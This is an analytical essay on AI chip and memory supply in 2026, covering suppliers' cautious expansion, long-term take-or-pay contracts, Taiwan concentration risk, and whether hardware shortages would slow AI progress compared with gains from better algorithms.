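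A company that expands roughly in line with its sales will tend to be late when demand jumps. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that TSMC has kept its investment at around 30% of revenue for three years. In 2025, revenue rose by 36% and investment by 37%. For 2026, TSMC forecasts revenue growth of 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and the midpoint of its investment budget range is 52% above the 2025 figure.

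When an analyst asked on TSMC's January call whether AI demand was real, Wei admitted to being "very nervous" and said that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. On the July call, Wei explained that customers tell the truth about what they expect to need, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each expect to win half of a market, for example, their forecasts add up to 150% of it. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres and racks to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage.

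Maruccia, in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, relays a report that TSMC also refused requests from NVIDIA and Broadcom for more AI chips. Maruccia compares the outcome TSMC fears to the period after the pandemic boom, when its margins shrank and production lines stood idle.

Memory makers have even more reason to be careful. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, describes a cycle in which they all expand during a boom, and two or three years later there is too much memory and prices collapse. This happened after the 2018 boom and again in 2023. Micron lost more than $5 billion in 2023, according to CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*.

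Investors remember these losses too. In March 2026, Micron said it would invest more than $25 billion in its fiscal year, while analysts had expected $22.4 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reports that the spending plan overshadowed a generally upbeat sales forecast. By June, Micron planned to invest $27 billion, which was less than analysts then expected, and S&P Global (2026) read this as a sign of discipline.

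### Contracts that move the risk to buyers

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August 2026 that memory makers' earlier long-term contracts lasted only 12 months and were little more than a handshake. Most of Micron's new contracts run to the end of 2030 on "take-or-pay" terms, so customers must pay for an agreed volume each year even if they don't take it. Fortune (2026) reports that customers have put up $22 billion as a guarantee, which they lose if they back out.

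The largest contracts also set a price range. The ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. The floor is high enough to give Micron a better gross margin than at the peak of any earlier boom, according to International Business Times Australia's *Micron Warns Customers Who Skip Long-Term Chip Contracts Risk Losing Future Memory*. Tom's Hardware's *Crushing shortages have pushed long-term supply agreements for SSDs and HDDs* reports that Sandisk, which makes flash storage, has similar agreements of up to five years with quarterly volume commitments.

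| Supplier | Usual length | What the contracts cover | What customers put up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 5 years; 3 for some smaller customers | about half of revenue or more, once all are signed | $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in bank guarantees |
| Samsung | 5 years, extended by a year every year | 60–70% of DRAM and flash capacity (planned) | advance payments, about a quarter received by August |
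| SK Hynix | 5 years | about ten customers | deposits that vary by customer |
| Sandisk | up to 5 years | not given | not given |

Samsung's total advance payments from customers rose by 70% in the first half of 2026, according to *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* (Wang, 2026).

However, the contracts move only part of the risk. Micron says its first agreements guarantee at least $100 billion of revenue. Over five years that is $20 billion a year, or about 15% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half. At that rate, the guaranteed revenue would cover less than two years of investment, before any running costs.

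Customers might also try to get out of the contracts. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, quoted by CNA, said that pessimists expect the contracts to hold only while memory is scarce. A customer that left would lose its deposit, but deposits cover only about a fifth of the guaranteed revenue. If prices fell far enough, breaking the contract could save a customer more than the deposit it lost, though Micron could still sue for the rest of the revenue.

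There is some evidence that the contracts lead to more factories. In autumn 2026, Micron raised its investment plans for fiscal 2027, partly because the agreements gave it a clearer view of demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Most of the increase will pay for cleanrooms that open in late 2028 or later. A company with such contracts can decide to build sooner, but construction still takes almost as long.

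ASML's down payments serve the same purpose as the memory makers' deposits, but Khaleej Times reports that ASML is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company did not want to fill those years with early customers and then have to turn later ones away.

### What happens to smaller customers

Long-term contracts reduce the supply available to other customers. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, puts the contracted share at up to 70% of memory makers' capacity. If a manufacturer with 70% of its capacity under contract lost 10% of its output and still met those contracts, its other customers would get a third less. A 20% loss would cut their supply by two-thirds.

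Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, has warned customers without contracts that they "may not be able to get much allocation" in the next shortage. Micron benefits if customers believe this, but Sadana also said companies that buy only when prices are low were already having more trouble getting memory than committed customers.

Small companies can get these contracts. Nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with smaller car-industry suppliers, and some of those agreements were for three years instead of five. The contracts are harder for companies that cannot predict their needs or afford a deposit, such as start-ups. These companies would do better in a glut, when they could buy at the market price while contracted customers were still paying the floor price.

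Tom's Hardware argues that ordinary buyers may eventually benefit, because guaranteed demand makes manufacturers more willing to build factories. Those buyers would benefit only once the factories opened, and contracted customers might take most of the extra output too. Sandisk's volume commitments, for example, increase over the life of the contracts.

### Prudence or underinvestment?

Suppliers have reason to expand slowly because AI spending could fall quickly. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, as saying that chipmakers would be affected quickly if the biggest buyers slowed their spending because of funding costs or delays to AI labs' new models. Most of a chip factory's costs remain when it has no orders, so TSMC could not save much by making fewer wafers.

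Stratechery accepts that TSMC's caution is rational but argues that it passes the risk on to cloud companies, which lose revenue when they cannot get chips. In this view, asking TSMC to build more will not help, because it means asking TSMC to take the risk back. TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers to Intel or Samsung, but few customers want to be the first to depend on a less proven factory. Wei denied in October that TSMC was leaving business for others, saying it wanted every opportunity it could get.

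Scarcity has been profitable. Micron (2026) reported a gross margin of 84.6% for the quarter that ended in May 2026, up from 37.7% a year earlier. Revenue rose from $9.3 billion to $41.5 billion, while the cost of goods sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Most of the extra revenue must therefore have come from higher prices.

A rough calculation shows why memory makers as a group might prefer to keep their total output small. Suppose prices fall by 1.25% for every 1% increase in the world's memory supply, and Micron makes 25% of that supply. The table starts from Micron's results for that quarter and ignores the cost of new factories.

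| | Change in price | Micron's revenue | Cost of goods | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | none | $41.5 billion | $6.4 billion | $35.1 billion |
| All makers expand by 20% | −25% | $37.3 billion | $7.7 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Only Micron expands by 20% | −6% | $46.6 billion | $7.7 billion | $39.0 billion |

Each company gains if only it expands, but all of them lose if they all expand. Competition should therefore push them to expand unless they coordinate, as the class-action lawsuit over DRAM alleges.

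High margins alone do not show whether suppliers held back deliberately or were surprised by demand, because both would produce them. Suppliers' later investment favours the second explanation. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 plants at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Micron also increased its investment after customers took on some of the risk. But suppliers have kept some of the benefits of scarcity. Micron's floor prices would protect unusually high margins for years, and TSMC's finance chief has said that the company's disciplined capacity planning keeps its factories full and supports its profits.

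### Dependence on one company or one place

Dependence on one supplier is a risk even when there is no shortage, because a single accident or political decision could stop much of the supply. ASML, for example, depends on Zeiss for key optics in its machines. Advanced chips are scarce as well, and TechSoda reports that TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers.

An earthquake in Taiwan could ruin unfinished wafers. TSMC would have about 560,000 N3 wafers in progress if it made 160,000 a month and each took three and a half months. If an earthquake destroyed a tenth of them, and AI chips accounted for 60% of those, AI companies would lose about 34,000 wafers. At six Rubin GPUs per wafer, that is about 200,000 GPUs, or nearly three months of NVIDIA's shipments at the December 2026 rate. A factory with spare capacity could replace the wafers within months, but TSMC has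 no spare capacity.

A blockade would be much worse, because almost all the supply would disappear at once. But if there were a 2% chance each year that one would stop all of Taiwan's chip exports for a year, the average loss would be 2% of output a year, far smaller than the 20% packaging shortfall that Counterpoint estimated for 2026. Stratechery doubts that companies will pay to insure themselves against an event that may never happen, and expects them to support a second manufacturer only when shortages force them to.

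TSMC's factories in Arizona do not yet solve this problem. The first has been in volume production since late 2024, and Wei says it has almost as few defects as factories in Taiwan. But its AI chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona.

In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but gave no schedule. Morningstar describes the expansion as a hedge against tariffs and geopolitical risk, and suspects that TSMC is being vague to keep its options open. TSMC expects the completed Arizona site to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Packages made there would still need insulating film and glass cloth from Japan.

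Export rules can also interrupt supply, and people disagree about how they affect the risk to Taiwan. Stratechery argues that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's factories without an invasion, and that China has less reason to do this if its own companies depend on the factories. It therefore supports selling NVIDIA chips to China and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling advanced AI chips to China on national-security grounds.

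In 2026, conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies of some chemicals and gases, but TSMC's revenue still rose by 12% in the second quarter and 16% in the third. TSMC keeps stocks of materials such as helium and hydrogen. Stocks give a factory time to find another supplier, so they help most when the material comes from several countries. They would help less with a material such as Nittobo's glass cloth, because customers have approved few alternatives and Nittobo has little to spare.

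## Whether hardware shortages would slow AI progress

Cautious suppliers slow AI progress only if better models depend on a growing supply of hardware. Those who think they do argue that better AI needs more computing, which requires more chips, memory and cooled space. They say the supply of these grows more slowly than demand, and that nothing else can make up the difference.

"Slow" could mean that computing capacity grows less than buyers want, that it grows less than it used to, or that it stops growing. Buyers are getting less than they want. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a small cluster of GPUs and found everything booked. By May, hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Judging whether growth has slowed or could stop requires figures for capacity.

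### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3. The measure ignores memory, and the totals include chips that customers have received but not yet installed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

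In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when NVIDIA began selling the H100 in large numbers and the computing power sold grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also found signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

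Computing capacity is very unlikely to stop growing soon, because chips last for years and each quarter's sales add to the total. Customers bought about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales had stayed at that level, the total would still have risen by 80% in 2026, from 20 million to 36 million, and by 44% in 2027. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly 50 million by the end of 2026.

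Capacity can also grow faster than the number of chips:

growth in computing power = growth in units × growth in computing power per unit

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPU rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore 2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21 times as powerful. Suppose that each year new chips became 60% more powerful and manufacturers made 60% more of them. The computing power sold would then grow 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.6-fold a year. If a shortage cut the growth in units to 20%, the computing power sold would still grow 1.2 × 1.6 ≈ 1.9-fold a year.

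A more powerful chip often needs more of the scarce parts, as NVIDIA's B300 needed more HBM. But a Vera Rubin rack has the same amount of HBM as the earlier GB300 rack and 2.3 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed. When HBM is the bottleneck, a change like that more than doubles the computing power manufacturers can build with the same amount of memory.

### Does better AI need more computing?

The argument that hardware shortages would slow AI progress rests on a long trend of growth in computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calls the growth of computing for training and research crucial to improving models.

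Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high, so training compute may be growing more slowly than it appears.

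A very large model can also disappoint. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts that OpenAI released one in February 2025, announced its retirement in April and shut it down in July. If the model was too expensive to run, however, its withdrawal may have resulted from limited hardware.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only a small share of the current supply of chips. The 1,000 Vera Rubin racks that NVIDIA was shipping each month in December 2026 could finish one in about 20 days at a fifth of their peak 16-bit speed. Developers need far more computing than this because they run many experiments before the final training run and then serve the model to users. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs, which leaves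 research as the main use. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The first premise is therefore true of AI development as a whole, even though a better model does not always need a larger training run.

### Is demand outrunning supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's hardware could generate. In its scenario, all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for reading memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 test runs of a similar model. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, close to the 32% that Adiletta and colleagues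 measured during decode on H100s.

| Input tokens for every 1,000 of output | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. It expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If demand was at the top of that range and came mostly from coding agents with long inputs, demand was already eight times supply. If demand was at the bottom and most inputs were short, it would take just over four years to overtake supply.

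The tenfold growth rate is based partly on the number of tokens that Google and other companies actually processed, so they must have had enough hardware to process them. They could serve ten times as many tokens with roughly three times the computing power by using smaller models and better software, or by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI's comparison is therefore evidence for a shortage of large models at current prices, but not for a shortage of AI-generated text in general.

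The capacity to run AI agents has also grown faster than arithmetic speed suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a measure of this capacity that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

#### Frontier developers' share

The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold, or roughly fourfold a year, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only about 15–20% of the AI computing in operation. Even with xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the share was probably less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller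 companies' models and other kinds of AI.

This leaves room to grow for only a few years. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's computing and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would have 80% after about three years. From then on they could grow little faster than chip production, so the supply of chips would limit the leading developers much more directly than it does now.

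### Better algorithms as a substitute

A more efficient training method produces a better model on the same hardware. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Multiplying this factor by the growth in hardware gives the growth in effective computing.

The table compares possible growth rates for a leading developer. Only the first row uses recent estimates for both rates. The last column assumes that every tenfold increase in effective computing improves models by the same amount.

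| | Hardware | Efficiency | Effective computing | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 4× | 6× | 24× | 100% |
| Hardware grows at the world rate | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 85% |
| The same, with slower research | 2.5× | 4× | 10× | 72% |
| No hardware growth | 1× | 6× | 6× | 56% |
| The same, with much slower research | 1× | 3× | 3× | 35% |

A large drop in hardware growth would slow progress by only 15% if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but they might not, because researchers need computing to find and test better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' estimate also covers years when developers' hardware was growing quickly, so efficiency might not continue to improve sixfold a year without that growth. The lower research rates in the table are guesses, because no one has seen how fast algorithms improve when a leading developer's computing stops growing.

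Better algorithms also reduce the cost of using models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper inference makes new uses worthwhile, and the resulting demand for hardware offsets some of the saving.

The premise that nothing can make up for scarce hardware is therefore the weakest of the four. Better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI progress than hardware has, but they can't fully replace hardware because they partly depend on it.

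### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of GPUs

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that store models in fewer bits, is more pessimistic. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that the problem is physical, because smaller transistors make the memory wall worse.

In this account, GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. The gains since then came from one-time improvements, such as 16-bit numbers, special circuits for matrix multiplication, HBM, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Going below 4 bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. Improvements to whole racks would also run out, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

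Dettmers accepts that larger models perform better, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing used. While GPUs improved exponentially, the cost of each gain stayed roughly level. Without those improvements, the cost rises exponentially. In December 2025, he estimated that models could keep growing this way for one or two more years.

Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarizes a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels. Fu argues that developers waste most of the computing capacity they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their GPUs' peak arithmetic, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could make use of much of the rest. Fu also points out that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so they did not show what the newest clusters of more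 than 100,000 GPUs could do. Together AI sells access to GPUs, so it has an interest in this view.

Some evidence supports Fu's figures. The Information reported that, according to an internal memo, xAI was using around 11% of the peak arithmetic capacity of about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Raising that to 20% would add as much computing as 400,000 more GPUs running at 11%.

However, this kind of gain is also limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double useful output once, as much as sales of new computing power grow in nine months. Even full utilization would bring only a fivefold gain, equal to less than two years of that growth. In decode, most of the unused arithmetic capacity cannot be used.

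Rubin is the first real test of Dettmers's claim that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. It has 2.3 times the 4-bit speed of the GB300 generation and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, without using fewer bits per number. That is a large gain per chip, but the gain per dollar, which is the measure Dettmers uses, is smaller because memory has become so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that chips' cost-effectiveness has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes almost nine years, so most of the recent growth in computing has come from spending more money. Dettmers is right that this growth depends on spending, but the claim that GPUs have stopped improving is too strong.

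Dettmers also warned that hardware would become a liability if research produced larger gains than scaling. Kaplan's account suggests that research has produced the larger gains, yet GPU rental prices rose in 2026. Better algorithms made models more useful, which increased demand for the hardware to run them. Dettmers's examples of small Chinese companies that come close to the frontier with modest resources further weaken the case that chip shortages slow progress.

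### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limits on chip supply at the time. It expected manufacturers to expand production enough that one developer could train a model on about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

The chip forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's later study found that packaging and HBM did limit production in 2025, although N3 wafers then ran short as well. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. If that total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed 600 million by the end of 2029, and a run on 100 million would take about a sixth of it. If it only doubled each year, it would reach about 270 million, and the same run would need more than a third. The lower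 end of the range looks safe, but the central estimate depends on several more years of fast growth and on one company getting a large share of the chips.

The forecast was that electricity would be a tighter limit than chips, with enough power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations and enough chips for 9 × 10²⁹. In 2026, however, chips were the tighter limit. The chip shortage has itself reduced demand for power, so power could still be the tighter limit in 2030 if the shortage eases.

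### Electricity and money

Developers have so far found electricity for very large sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 690,000 in March 2026. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whereas a new TSMC factory usually takes three to five years to reach full output.

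Enough power for AI data centres is becoming harder to find. A year's worth of Vera Rubin racks, shipped at NVIDIA's December rate, would need 2.7 gigawatts at full power, more than the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. By comparison, the 700,000 H100-equivalents at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle need about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Where a power line takes longer to build than the data centre, electricity could replace chips as the bottleneck as soon as chip supply improves.

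Money did not limit the largest buyers in early 2026. Chiam and colleagues wrote that cloud companies would have spent more if there had been enough silicon, and that forecasts of Google's investment for the year had roughly doubled. In the longer run, money may be a tighter limit than chip supply. Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and found that this investment already took up most of the cloud companies' operating profits.

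If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, buyers have to multiply their spending by about 1.9 each year (2.5 ÷ 1.3) to keep computing capacity growing 2.5-fold annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would then reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or more than 5% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth at the recent pace cannot last unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly, because even flat spending would add computing capacity for years.

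### Who goes short first

Small companies have the least protection from shortages. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Start-ups usually have to rent what those companies and their smaller rivals have left. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that universities and governments also held a shrinking share of AI computing power before the 2026 shortages.

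The largest customers can get around a shortage by paying more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a site the size of Colossus 1 would cost $15 billion to build. The comparison is rough because the rent also covers part of Colossus 2 and New Carlisle uses cheaper chips, but paying anything close to the construction cost every year is a sign of severe scarcity. The deal also shows that scarce chips can move to a developer that has more use for them.

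Chiam and colleagues reported that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more computing power. Epoch AI expects developers to charge more for their best models and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. Those users may hardly notice the change, because small models soon match what the largest models could do earlier.

Developers do not publish how they divide scarce chips between customers, training and research. A final training run is relatively easy to protect because it uses a modest share of the chips and the next product depends on it. Paying customers bring in the money for more chips. Research experiments are probably the easiest to postpone because no customer is waiting for them and they have no fixed release date. Postponing them would slow improvement in the algorithms that have been making up for scarce hardware,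 though the effect would take months to appear.
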